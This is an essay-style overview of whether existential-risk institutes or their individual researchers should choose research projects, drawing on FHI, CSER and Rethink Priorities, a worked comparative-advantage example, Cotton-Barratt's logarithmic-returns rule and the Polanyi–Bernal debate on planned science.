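# Who should set the research agenda in existential-risk institutes: the institute or its researchers

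## What it means to set a research agenda

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing its long-term potential. A small number of research institutes study such risks and how to reduce them. A research agenda is the set of questions a person or organisation intends to work on, in some order of priority. Like any research organisation, each institute has to settle, explicitly or by default, whether its leaders or its researchers set the agenda, and people disagree about which group should.

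Four organisations supply most of the examples:

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed on 16 April 2024.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which started in 2012. It appears on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* page as one of three centres, and it remains open in 2026 with a director in post, as the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae* page shows.
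- The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, which did philosophy, economics and psychology for people trying to do the most good. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.
- Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and other organisations on several causes, still active in 2026, when Rethink Priorities has a core budget of $7.5 million.

Only FHI and CSER put existential risk at the centre of their work, but all four institutes have had to decide who sets their research agenda.

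Much of the research is called macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale considerations should guide efforts to improve humanity's long-term future. According to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Macrostrategy research*, the field has no single agreed term, and probably only dozens of people do the AI-related version of it as their main work. With so few researchers, a director who reassigns five people changes what a noticeable share of the field works on.

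Macrostrategy is also partly research into what to research. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who were making the case for a new existential-risk organisation called Convergence, sort research into values (what to aim for), strategy (how best to reach a high-level goal) and tactics (how to carry out a plan). They note that strategy research includes asking whether to continue it. An institute for wheat diseases does not normally research whether it should study something else. By contrast, Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his closing history of the institute, that one of the earliest discussions at FHI was about how to set research priorities, and that it influenced much of the later work. A researcher there could rewrite the institute's agenda in the course of her ordinary job.

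### Five decisions under one name

"Setting the agenda" can mean any of five decisions. The examples in the table belong to an imaginary biosecurity researcher.

| Decision | Example | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Reduce existential risk | Founding funder or director; sometimes the group; hardly ever one researcher |
| Broad area | Engineered pandemics | Funder, director or group |
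| Project | How often do dangerous pathogens escape from laboratories? | Funder, director, group or researcher |
| Method | A database of past accidents rather than interviews | Usually the researcher; sometimes a group leader, or a funder through grant conditions |
| Path to impact | Brief health ministries rather than only publish in journals | Funder, director, group or researcher |

One of these decisions can change while the others stay the same. FHI's website carried eight versions of its mission between 2005 and 2020, and Sandberg judges that the goals stayed fairly clear throughout, but the research areas changed. The ethics of human enhancement took up much of the first few years. Around 2010 the institute turned towards catastrophic risks and AI, because further work on enhancement looked likely to matter less. Sandberg carried on with neuroethics, which he could do only because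 nobody required each project to fit the institute's chosen areas.

Funders can influence an institute's agenda almost down to the level of individual projects. Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025) invites donors to support a single department. Within the worldview investigations department, it asks for $825,000 for work on prioritising between causes and $130,000 for work on the social and policy implications of digital consciousness. A donor who funds the latter is choosing something close to a project. Funders also influence how research is meant to have an impact. *How to make Theories of Change deliver societal impact* (Hessels, van Rijn and colleagues, 2023) describes how many funders now use a theory of change (an account of the steps by which research should lead to a better outcome) while a project is still being designed. Someone else may therefore decide the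 audience for a question that the researcher chose freely.

Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2018), in *Autonomy and Authority in Public Research Organisations*, use two terms from the management scholar Lotte Bailyn. A researcher with strategic autonomy chooses which problems to work on, while one with operational autonomy chooses how to tackle a problem, whoever picked it. Yang, Criscuolo and Sharapov, in *Autonomous inventions, problem formulation, and inventive outcomes*, report that earlier research on R&D teams found that operational autonomy helps creativity, but that the effects of strategic autonomy remain underexplored. Few people want to tell a philosopher how to construct an argument, so the disagreement is mainly about strategic autonomy. Studies of "autonomy" therefore support letting researchers pick their projects only if they measured that kind.

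### Direction and researcher autonomy

Direction means that the institute, through its leaders or a collective process, decides which projects a researcher works on, while researcher autonomy means that the researcher decides, within whatever mission the institute has. A vote among colleagues also counts as direction, because a researcher who is outvoted has to work on what the others chose.

Both definitions concern the project and leave the other four decisions open, so they are narrower than Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez's definition of autonomy as discretion over goals "and/or" methods, plus control over the work process. Under the broader definition, a researcher whose director picks every topic might still count as autonomous if nobody interferes with how she works, and the wording would hide most of the dispute.

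Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez describe three ideal types of public research organisation. In the autonomous type, for which they suggest France's CNRS, researchers choose their topics, dominate hiring and are protected by tenure. In the heteronomous type, which might include NASA and national agricultural institutes, managers set the strategy, hire staff and assign projects. Managed organisations, possibly including Germany's Max Planck institutes, fall between the two. Their directors set the long-term lines of research, project leaders have wide freedom within those lines, and everyone below project leader has much less. The typology is a set of propositions for others to test, and it is not based on data about how particular institutes behave. FHI would fit it badly. At its largest, FHI let people start subgroups with wide autonomy, much as in the autonomous type, but employed them on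 short contracts without tenure.

Someone can also have the right to decide without controlling the decision. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whom Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez follow here, call the right formal authority and the control real authority. Real authority depends on who has the relevant knowledge. If only one person at the institute understands the branch of probability theory behind a proposal, a director with the right to choose projects may still approve whatever that person recommends.

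### The instruments of influence

Leaders can direct research in at least seven ways, not only by giving orders. They are listed here from least to most by how strongly each affects the choice of a particular project once a researcher is in post.

1. Hiring settles who will be making the choices and then leaves them alone.
2. The length of a contract matters because it comes up for renewal. On a contract of two or three years, the usual term at FHI, a researcher has reason to wonder what the person renewing it would like to see, even if that person never mentions it.
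3. A published agenda tells everyone what the institute thinks important. GPI published agendas in philosophy, economics and psychology. Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations Team Research Agendas* (2024) describes its lists of projects as not exhaustive and asks prospective donors to get in touch about what the team should focus on, so an agenda of this kind is partly an offer to funders and binds the staff only loosely.
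4. Advice concerns one person and one project. It is harder to ignore than a document, especially when it comes from whoever renews the contract.
5. Internal funding lets leaders with discretionary money create posts, pay for chosen projects or open a new unit and appoint its head. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* traces several of its most influential lines of work to unrestricted gifts. Expensive equipment would strengthen the leaders' hand further, but research on extinction mostly needs salaries and desks, and Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez expect researchers in such cheap fields to go their own way more easily if they can raise money themselves.
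6. Assignment gives a researcher a project, or part of one.
7. A veto overrides a choice that the researcher has already made.

The order of the last two is arguable. A director who vetoes one project a year leaves researchers far more freedom than one who assigns every project, because each assignment rules out all the alternatives. Hiring exerts the least immediate pressure on this scale, but over ten years it probably shapes an institute's output more than anything else on the list.

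### Three hard cases

Suppose an institute hires only people who already want to study nuclear winter, then lets them choose their own projects. By the definitions above they have full autonomy, yet their work looks the same as it would if a director had assigned every project. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez count selecting recruits who fit the organisation's strategy among the ways leaders gain influence over agendas, which seems right. A useful test is whether a researcher who loses interest in nuclear winter can switch to supervolcanoes and keep her job. If she can, her autonomy is real, and the institute只 predicted her interests well. If she would lose her job, she was under direction all along but had no reason to notice while her interests matched the institute's. Asking researchers whether they feel free therefore reveals little about who shaped the institute's work as a whole.

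The distinction between directed and free research leaves out the funder. A researcher whose institute lets her study anything, but whose salary comes from a grant for one topic, is neither directed by her institute nor free. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez expect individual project grants, in general, to strengthen researchers against their own managers, but they also expect outsiders to gain influence unless the grant is for curiosity-driven work. The grant holds the researcher to her own earlier choice if she proposed the topic, but the funder made the choice if she changed her interests to fit a call for proposals. Sandberg admits that in FHI's lean early years, paying the bills could mean that staff researched less relevant topics. A team can also combine commissioned work with its own agenda, as Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations Team* does by acting as both a consultancy and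 a think tank. A poor institute that stops directing its researchers in order to give them freedom may only be passing the choice of topic to its funders.

A junior researcher may ask to be told what to do. She keeps her autonomy if she can later drop the suggested project, because then she has only chosen to follow advice. If the answer binds her, she is under direction, though with her consent. She may not know which applies, since the person she asked probably has a say in her next contract. An institute could instead give her time to learn how to choose, a middle course between assigning her a project and leaving her alone. FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018 and gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, looks like an attempt at that. An institute can also sensibly have different rules for different people, since directing newcomers doesn't settle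 how much direction a senior researcher should accept.

### Where people disagree

Most positions people in this field hold concern the project and the path to impact. A fair sample is the 2020 thread *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The discussion soon widened to how much an organisation should plan its research.

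The person who opened the thread thought that drawing such a diagram might show that work that fascinates the researchers has no clear route to the outcomes the organisation wants, which would usually be a reason to give it less priority. Another contributor wanted nearly all organisations to plan explicitly and usually to publish their plans, mainly because publishing makes leaders think harder. A contributor with experience of a small organisation in a young field was sceptical of strategy documents. They thought that whoever sets priorities, whether researchers following their own interests or managers defining tasks, should have been given the job partly for being good at it, in which case a diagram mostly records what they already know. They also thought that researchers often need a lot of nudging towards formats and venues they find less rewarding, but that pushing too hard may damage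 their motivation, so an institute can reasonably defer to researchers who have thought the matter through.

The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and improve wellbeing, chose its path to impact before its projects. Staff worked out a theory of change, surveyed the people whose decisions they hoped to influence, and built the research agenda on the replies. That order should matter to a researcher who wants to keep her freedom to choose projects, because choosing an audience can largely determine the topics before anyone discusses them.

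No contributor proposed that researchers should choose the mission. This is only one thread from one community, and some of the agreement is probably due to selection, since people who reject an institute's mission seldom apply to work there. Selection may also affect the other decisions. The contributor who favoured explicit planning had found that staff at research organisations often disagreed, and that this had sometimes been the deciding factor in choosing a job.

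## Local prioritisation and external impact

An institute or researcher choosing between projects needs a way to compare them. Everyone involved wants "the most important work", but people mean different things by it. A researcher may mean the best thing she could do next, given what she knows and has already started. A donor may mean the work that makes the most difference to the world, whoever does it. The researcher and the donor can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same project and both be right.

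### Working definitions

Local prioritisation means ranking the options open to one researcher or team, given their skills, funding, position and current work. External impact is the difference a piece of work makes to outcomes outside the institute, compared with what would have happened without it. Neither term has an agreed meaning in the field, so these are working definitions.

Local prioritisation means putting options in order, which requires a separate standard. A researcher could rank her options by how much she would enjoy them, how likely they are to win her a permanent job, or how much external impact she expects them to have. An institute with a mission cares most about the case where she ranks them by expected external impact.

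Let *v* be the value to the world of one unit of progress on a question, given what everyone else is doing, and let *p* be the number of units a particular researcher would make. An external ranking orders questions by *v*, while her local ranking includes only the questions she could take up and orders them by *p* × *v*. The local ranking therefore depends on external values, but differences in *p* can change the order.

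A researcher's options depend on how far ahead she looks. This month she can choose which paper to finish. Over five years she could retrain, move to a different institute or leave research, so the right choice for this month may be wrong in the longer term.

Local prioritisation, as defined here, restricts the resources and leaves open who benefits. "Local" can also describe the beneficiaries, which can cause confusion. *Researching priorities in local contexts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about how groups in different countries should set priorities, distinguishes doing the most good for the world with particular resources from doing the most good for a particular region. It cites a preliminary analysis in which health programmes were about ten times as cost-effective in Nigeria as in Colombia. A Colombian who wants to help the world might therefore do best by working remotely for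 an organisation abroad, but this would probably not make sense if the goal were to help Colombia.

### Ranking causes and counting citations

Comparing whole causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, differs from both of these. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's Research Scholars Programme, distinguished between causes' absolute and marginal priority in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for gold*. A problem's absolute priority is how much the world should spend on it in total, while its marginal priority is how much good a little more spending would do, which depends heavily on what people already spend. He thought climate change might rank high on absolute priority and much lower on marginal priority.

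Even a correct ranking of causes would not settle most choices between projects, because projects within one cause differ so much in value. Cotton-Barratt presented estimates for health programmes in developing countries in which the most cost-effective group did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the least. Nobody has comparable figures for research on existential risk, but if the spread is even a hundredth as wide, a researcher who moved to a better cause could still end up on a less valuable project.

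The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which assesses university research roughly every seven years, scores academic success separately from impact. According to the University of Warwick's *Impact Assessment in the Research Excellence Framework*, research outputs will make up 55% of the 2029 assessment, impact 25%, and strategy, people and research environment the other 20%. The official guidance, REF 2029 (2025), defines impact as an effect, change or benefit "beyond academia".

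Impact as the REF defines it is close to external impact, with two differences. The definition doesn't compare outcomes with what would have happened anyway, so a university could claim credit for advice that a ministry was about to receive from someone else. It also leaves out effects on other academics. If a philosopher at GPI had persuaded fifty researchers elsewhere to abandon an unproductive line of research, she would have changed outcomes outside her institute but had no REF impact until somebody outside the universities benefited.

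In *What is global-priorities-relevant research?*, The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, offers a candidate definition of direct impact as the value of the information that research gives to people, governments and funders who have choices to make. Under this definition, a dull negative result could have more direct impact than a much-cited paper that would change nobody's decision. This is a good test for much policy research, but it misses benefits such as training a newcomer or making a young field respectable.

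Two studies of people who change topic give evidence about *p*, the progress someone would make after a switch. They measure it mainly by academic success, so they can't show whether the new question was valuable enough to justify the switch. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that new work tends to have less impact the further researchers move from their previous work, across fields, career stages and funding contexts. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty as early as doctoral admissions. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations. The study found suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of the admission penalty, so contacts probably matter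 as well as skills.

### Who has the information

The table lists the facts needed to make the two judgements. The right-hand column gives tendencies, and a well-connected researcher or an unusually attentive director would be an exception to several rows.

| What someone needs to know | Who tends to know it |
|---|---|
| How quickly this researcher would make progress on each option | The researcher and her close collaborators; an experienced supervisor if she is new |
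| What her contract, grants and contacts allow | The researcher and the director |
| How much work others are doing or planning | Funders, who see proposals from many institutes; directors; specialists in the question |
| Whether anyone would use the result | The officials, engineers or funders who would have to use it |
| What would have happened without the work | Nobody directly; someone has to estimate it |

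The top two rows are mostly about *p*, which the researcher is usually better placed to judge. She knows, for example, that the dataset is three-quarters finished, or that she has come to dread the subject. The other rows concern the outside world, where knowledge is more scattered and someone has to collect it deliberately. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Cotton-Barratt says that part of strategy work is asking which kinds of research will be plentiful and which scarce. A researcher can't work that out from her own plans alone.

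Even afterwards, it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. In *AMA*, a 2020 question-and-answer session, Cotton-Barratt described how the Research Scholars Programme tried to assess this. Its managers looked at where scholars went next and how useful their work had been. They asked scholars what they would probably have done without the programme, and compared them with applicants who had narrowly missed joining. They also used their own impressions of whom they had helped. He thought they were still learning, and the numbers were small.

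A programme can learn whether it helped its own scholars without ranking everyone's projects or deciding whether nuclear winter is a better topic than engineered pandemics. Likewise, knowing which topic is better would not show whether the programme had helped them.

### An exchange about CSER's work

In April 2022 Matthijs Maas, a researcher at CSER, posted *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It was an edited version of a talk he had given in March. CSER had grown to 28 people, who worked on AI, biological risks, environmental collapse and the study of existential risk itself. The projects Maas described ranged from competition law for AI companies to volcanoes that could damage undersea cables, and he estimated that he had covered less than half of the centre's work from the previous few years.

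Nuño Sempere, who was looking for ways to estimate the value of research, wrote in the comments that some parts of CSER seemed fairly valuable and others "essentially dead weight". He expected the most valuable work in the talk to be worth at least a hundred times as much as the least valuable if he compared it all in pairs. He asked whether Maas had the same impression, and whether a donor could fund some parts of CSER but not others.

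Maas replied that he had no well-thought-out views on how the lines of work ranked, and was mostly trying to understand the scenarios in which his own work might matter more or less. He added that some projects might look more impactful simply because he knew them better and could explain what they were for. He said that donors and large grant-makers commonly supported particular themes. The donation form didn't clearly offer that choice, but a donor could arrange it by emailing the director.

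The reply shows that one researcher at a leading institute, Maas, worked without a considered ranking of his colleagues' projects and didn't seem to think he needed one. But he was then mapping how work on AI governance might lead to good long-term outcomes, including the assumptions each route depended on, so the reply doesn't show indifference to external impact. It also isn't a clear example of local prioritisation. Asking when a project would matter is a step towards ranking one's options, but Maas didn't say what else he could have been doing.

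CSER may still have had a ranking. CSER (2022) described the post as a personal overview, and the director may well have had firm views. A researcher also has an obvious reason not to answer when a stranger asks him in public which of his colleagues contribute little, even if he has an opinion.

Maas neither accepted nor disputed Sempere's estimate, so the exchange didn't test it either. In Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), six researchers compared 15 documents, and their valuations sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, which is a reason to be cautious about any one person's ranking.

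Much of the apparent disagreement between Sempere and Maas comes from the different decisions they faced. Sempere was asking a donor's question. A donor can move money from volcano research to AI much faster than a volcanologist can change fields, and needs to compare CSER's projects with one another and with everything else they could fund. Maas was planning his next paper and mainly had to compare the papers he could write himself. His answer leaves open the separate question of whether CSER's less direct projects were worth funding.

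### Two researchers and two questions

Suppose each unit of progress is worth 10 on question X and 4 on question Y. In a year, researcher A would make 3 units of progress on X or 4 on Y. Researcher B would make 0.5 on X or 3 on Y. There are four ways to assign the two researchers to these questions.

| Assignment | Value from A | Value from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on X | 30 | 5 | 35 |
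| A on X, B on Y | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Both on Y | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| A on Y, B on X | 16 | 5 | 21 |

B should work on Y even though X comes first in the external ranking. If a director read the ranking as an instruction and moved B to X, the institute would lose a sixth of its total value.

A is better than B at both questions, but B works on Y because B has a comparative advantage in it, meaning that B gives up less by taking it on. For each unit of Y, A gives up three-quarters of a unit of X, while B gives up only a sixth. Cotton-Barratt illustrated comparative advantage with Harry Potter characters. Hermione is the best of three friends at research, potions and wand work, but she can't do all three. She should do the research, because Harry is tolerable at potions and neither of her friends is any good at research.

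The external values don't have to be exact. B should switch to X only if a unit of X is worth more than six times a unit of Y, and A should leave X only if a unit of X is worth less than one and a third times a unit of Y. The true ratio in the example is 2.5, but anyone who knew only that it was between 1.4 and 5 could assign both people correctly. If nobody can tell whether the ratio is 2 or 20, though, B can't work out whether to switch, even with perfect self-knowledge.

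So far the example has ignored other teams. Suppose another team would make two of B's three units of progress on Y anyway. B's work on Y then adds only one unit, worth 4, while work on X would add a value of 5, provided nobody else would have made that progress anyway. B should now switch to X, although B's abilities and the values of the two questions have not changed. B might easily not know about the other team, but a funder who had read both proposals would.

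The example also treats every unit of progress on a question as equally valuable. Suppose instead that the first three units on X are worth 10 each and later ones 5 each, and that researcher C arrives with the same abilities as A. With A already working on X, C would add 15 there and 16 on Y. C should therefore choose Y purely because A is already working on X, even though their abilities are identical.

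### Marginal value and the rule of logarithmic returns

C's problem concerns marginal value, which is the value that one more unit of work adds to a question, given the work people are already doing on it. Using this idea requires knowing how quickly marginal value falls as more work goes into a field. Cotton-Barratt proposed a rule for this in a series of essays on FHI's website.

His four-step derivation began with a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture.

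1. Assume that the problem has a threshold, D. It stays completely unsolved until people have put in D units of work, and then they have solved it.
2. Nobody knows D. Assume that it lies between some lowest plausible value x and some highest plausible value y, and that any two stretches of the same proportional width are equally likely to contain it. D is then as likely to fall between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. This is a log-uniform distribution.
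3. The chance that z units of work will be enough is the share of the range that they cover, measured on a logarithmic scale: ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).
4. The chance that one more unit will solve the problem is the slope of that expression, 1/(zw), where w = ln(y/x). It falls in proportion to the work already put in.

If the problem could take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, w is about 9.2, and each doubling of the total work adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 therefore raises the chance as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with 10 added researcher-years instead of 1,000.

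Failure changes these chances because it rules out the possibility that the problem was easy enough to have been solved already. After z researcher-years without a solution, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(z ln(y/z)). This is about 0.22% after 100 researcher-years, twice what the original formula gives, and about 0.04% after 1,000. Ten times as much failed work therefore cuts the chance by a factor of five, rather than ten as in the original formula. These more encouraging figures assume that the problem can be solved within y researcher-years, which isn't true of every problem.

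Cotton-Barratt then extended the argument from one problem to a field of many. He assumed that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less beneficial to solve, and that no single discovery dwarfs all the others. Each tenfold step in difficulty then contains about as many problems as the last, with about the same total benefit, but takes ten times as much work. If people solve the easiest problems first, total benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of total work. He called this the "law of logarithmic returns", and *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) applies it to research, lobbying and industrial innovation.

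In practice, people don't solve problems in order of difficulty, so he checked two extremes. Researchers with perfect knowledge would start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the work required, and returns would still be roughly logarithmic over a central range. Researchers who knew nothing would work on every problem at once. In one simulation of this, with 100 problems that each took 5% more work than the one before, doubling the total work from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, rather than the 2 expected under the rule. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspected that even this gap was an artefact, since researchers usually find new questions as they go.

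If the rule holds, the value of a field's work is k ln(R) plus a constant, where R is the work so far and k reflects how much is at stake. One more researcher in a field of *n* adds k ln(1 + 1/n), which is about 0.095k in a field of 10 and about 0.005k in a field of 200. If k is the same in both, the newcomer does about 19 times as much good in the small field, so the large field is the better choice only if its k is more than about 19 times as large.

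The number of people in a field is only a rough proxy for R, which measures accumulated work. A field of 10 people that has existed for 40 years has accumulated 400 researcher-years, while a field of 200 in its first year has accumulated at most 200, so the smaller field is more crowded in terms of R. This is easy to miss when a topic looks neglected because people gave up on it.

The same arithmetic affects how long an early contribution lasts. Cotton-Barratt points out that research people don't do now will probably get done later, so its average value is a poor guide to the difference it makes. Adding one unit of work to a field that has accumulated 10 puts the field ahead by 0.095k. By the time the field would have reached 200 units anyway, the extra unit puts it ahead by only 0.005k, so most of the lead has gone unless the early result changed what people did next. For existential risk,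 much then depends on whether the lead comes before or after the danger the work was meant to help with.

Logarithmic returns also connect the individual's decision to the usual method for ranking causes. Cotton-Barratt writes the value of a little extra work as the product of three terms. Scale is the value of solving one more percent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage solved for each one-percent increase in work. Uncrowdedness is one divided by the work already going in. If returns are logarithmic, tractability stays the same as the field grows. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability seldom differs by more than a factor of 100 between the problems people seriously consider. None of the three terms accounts for who will do the work, so a researcher can't use their product to determine her own best option.

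### How far to trust the rule

The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, results should arrive at a steady rate. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at such a rate. Cotton-Barratt notes that approvals of new drugs in the United States have risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing investment, though he concedes that approvals may have slowed for other reasons as well.

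He also expected the rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that used the number of first-rate contributors as a stand-in for progress and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. Existential-risk research is a new field, and with a square-root curve, moving from a field of 200 to an otherwise identical field of 10 multiplies a newcomer's contribution by about 4, compared with 19 for a logarithmic curve.

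*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes a broader family of curves in which marginal value is proportional to R^−η. The logarithmic rule has η = 1 and the square root has η = 0.5. According to the post, the funder Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell, which would reduce the small field's advantage to about 3. Cotton-Barratt replied that he still leaned towards his own assumption about how hard it is to find important breakthroughs, but that the alternative might suit a funder's opportunities, since there is almost no limit to the mediocre research someone could pay for. The less crowded field is better on all these curves, but the size of its advantage is uncertain by a factor of about six, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

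The rule is meant for problems people know little about, as a commenter on the tractability post pointed out, and it gives poor answers when the structure of the task is well understood. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doubling vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a great deal. Another commenter looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation to fund. A field can be empty for a reason, and the first researcher to enter it may spend a year finding out what that reason is.

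### Two opposite errors

Researchers are probably more likely to treat a good local choice as proof of impact. In the original example, B is right to work on Y. B would still be right if both questions were worth a thousandth as much, but the year's work would then be worth 0.012 instead of 12, so the best available option isn't necessarily a good one. The same is true for a whole institute. If it hired twenty people whose skills suit only minor questions, each might choose perfectly from the options open to them, and interviews about their choices would reveal no mistakes, but the institute would still achieve little.

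Good work can be similarly misleading as evidence of a programme's impact. When someone asked Cotton-Barratt what it would look like if the Research Scholars Programme had no impact, he imagined people doing fairly good things who would, on average, have done more if they had never joined, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly motivating.

Donors and outside critics are more likely to make the opposite mistake of treating a low external ranking as proof that someone chose badly. An evaluator who compared the two researchers' output would see 30 from A and 12 from B on the less valuable question, and might tell B to do what A does. B would then produce 5. The evaluator's figures are correct, but they don't show what B could produce on other questions. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave an extreme example in *You and your research*. Nobody he knew of in thirty years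 at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, and he didn't blame them, because nobody had any idea how to begin. He didn't excuse comfortable choices, though. He thought most scientists spent nearly all their time on problems they didn't expect to lead to great work.

Luck makes finished work harder to rank. In the problem that might take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, the first doubling of effort, from 1 researcher-year to 2, has about a 7.5% chance of success. If a dozen researchers each rightly make that effort on a separate problem of this kind, about eleven will fail, and a ranking by results would put those eleven at the bottom.

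A low ranking is still evidence, and a larger gap makes it stronger evidence. B's sixfold advantage on Y can outweigh any smaller difference in value. One commenter on the tractability post thought it would be surprising if personal fit varied by as much as a factor of 100. If so, and if Sempere's hundredfold range reflected the value of the questions rather than the researchers' skill or luck, few people working on the lowest-value questions could justify staying on grounds of fit alone. Some could retrain over a few years. For others, switching would not be worthwhile, and it would make more sense to take the ranking into account when making the next hire.

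## The case for letting researchers choose

The argument for letting researchers pick their own projects rests on three premises:

1. The people working on a question know better than anyone else whether it is ripe, meaning that someone could make real progress on it now.
2. In a young field, nobody can list the important questions in advance.
3. People do better work on questions they chose themselves, and an institute that offers freedom can recruit better people.

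If all three premises are true, an institute that hires well and then leaves its researchers alone should achieve more than one that assigns projects. The premises about knowledge and the premise about motivation are separate reasons to let researchers choose, so either would still matter without the other.

### Polanyi's jigsaw

The best-known defence of the first premise comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared science to finishing a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible with many helpers, and considered several ways to organise them.

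1. Give each helper an equal share of the pieces to work on alone. This would suit people shelling peas, who shell just as many whether or not they can see one another. It fails for a jigsaw because few of the pieces in any one share fit together.
2. Give each helper a complete set of duplicate pieces and combine the results at the end. The group then does little better than its best member would alone.
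3. Let everyone work on one puzzle in full view of the others. Whenever someone fits a piece, the rest look for the next step it makes possible. Each helper watches one stretch of the puzzle and one lot of loose pieces, so somebody usually spots an opening sooner than a person working alone would.
4. Put one person in charge of everybody. The helpers stop acting on their own initiative, and the group becomes only as effective as the person directing it.

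Polanyi thought that scientists already cooperate by reading published results, seeing what has become possible and choosing their next problem accordingly. He compared this to a market, where prices guide people's decisions as publications guide scientists' choices. He thought that science advances a step at a time because nobody can foresee the end result, and that it advances best if the most competent person decides each step. He concluded that central direction would almost halt progress.

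On this account, a good problem is neither too easy nor too hard for the person who takes it on. Judging that means estimating *p*, the progress a particular researcher would make. She may also be unable to explain her judgement to a director. Polanyi believed that nobody can fully write down the methods of science, which is why people learn them by apprenticeship. If he was right, a researcher can correctly judge that a problem is ready to solve and still fail to show it in a two-page proposal.

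Polanyi's main historical evidence was an episode he took part in. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi objected that universities should appoint the most eminent candidate, whatever the specialism. Manchester had done this with its chair of physics four times in a row, appointing specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, in that order. Polanyi joined the chemistry committee anyway and found its list vague and trivial. The committee recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, who was its professor of physical chemistry.

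The episode mostly shows that a list without funding changes very little. A director who pays salaries has more influence than the Royal Society had. Appointing the most eminent candidate also works only if a subject has already produced eminent people, as Polanyi accepted. He thought Manchester would have been wrong to favour subjects that had produced none. An institute looking for its first specialist in a neglected risk may have no eminent candidate.

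The philosopher Márta Fehér argues in *Science and Liberalism* that the jigsaw analogy shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary, and that Polanyi needed a different comparison, between science and a living organism, to argue that direction does harm. This is slightly unfair, because Polanyi did say what happens when one person takes charge of the puzzle. But he assumed that this person's judgement would replace everyone else's. If a supervisor only points out that nobody is working on the sky, the helpers stay as observant as before.

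Fehér also points out that the analogy works only if the pieces of knowledge fit together into one picture, and some of the work at an existential-risk institute may not. A specialist in competition law learns little about what to do next from a volcano researcher's progress. To that extent, the two are more like people shelling peas, whose work someone can divide up centrally without losing anything.

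### Bernal and planned science

Polanyi developed his views in a long dispute with J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist. Bernal (1938), in *The Social Function of Science*, argued that hunger, war and most disease persisted only because of outdated political and economic systems, and that nobody could call science properly applied until they were gone. He thought withholding money from useful research was only one step away from starving people. He believed that if scientists took no interest in the social effects of their work, other forces would drive it, and he wanted conscious, coordinated control instead. At a London conference in 1943, he said the wartime organisation of science had shown for the first time how to do scientific work quickly and effectively.

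Bernal started with the evils he wanted to remove and worked back to the research, while Polanyi thought research should follow whatever had just become possible, with practical benefits incidental. An existential-risk institute has to start roughly as Bernal did, with the catastrophes it exists to prevent.

An institute can start there without assigning projects. In the same essay, Bernal described scientists as willing collaborators who act on advice rather than orders. His later case for planning was also more modest. Bernal and Mackay (1966) observed that US federal spending on research had been doubling every four years and could not do so for much longer. Even a rich country would therefore have to choose between expensive projects, and would need criteria for choosing. This argument does not depend on socialism, and it applies to any institute with a limited budget for salaries.

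Bernal and Polanyi were arguing about whole countries. Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and was later horrified by the Lysenko affair, in which the state backed a false theory of heredity and suppressed genetics. A single institute can't do damage on that scale. If it chooses badly, a few people lose a few years, researchers elsewhere carry on, and anyone who disagrees strongly enough can leave. Polanyi's warning is therefore less alarming for an institute, though a field as small as macrostrategy has fewer researchers elsewhere to carry on. A reviewer of Bernal in The Spectator (1949) thought the balance between planning and originality was a matter of degree that depended on the subject and on people's temperaments. That seems a better guide for a director than either man's general theory.

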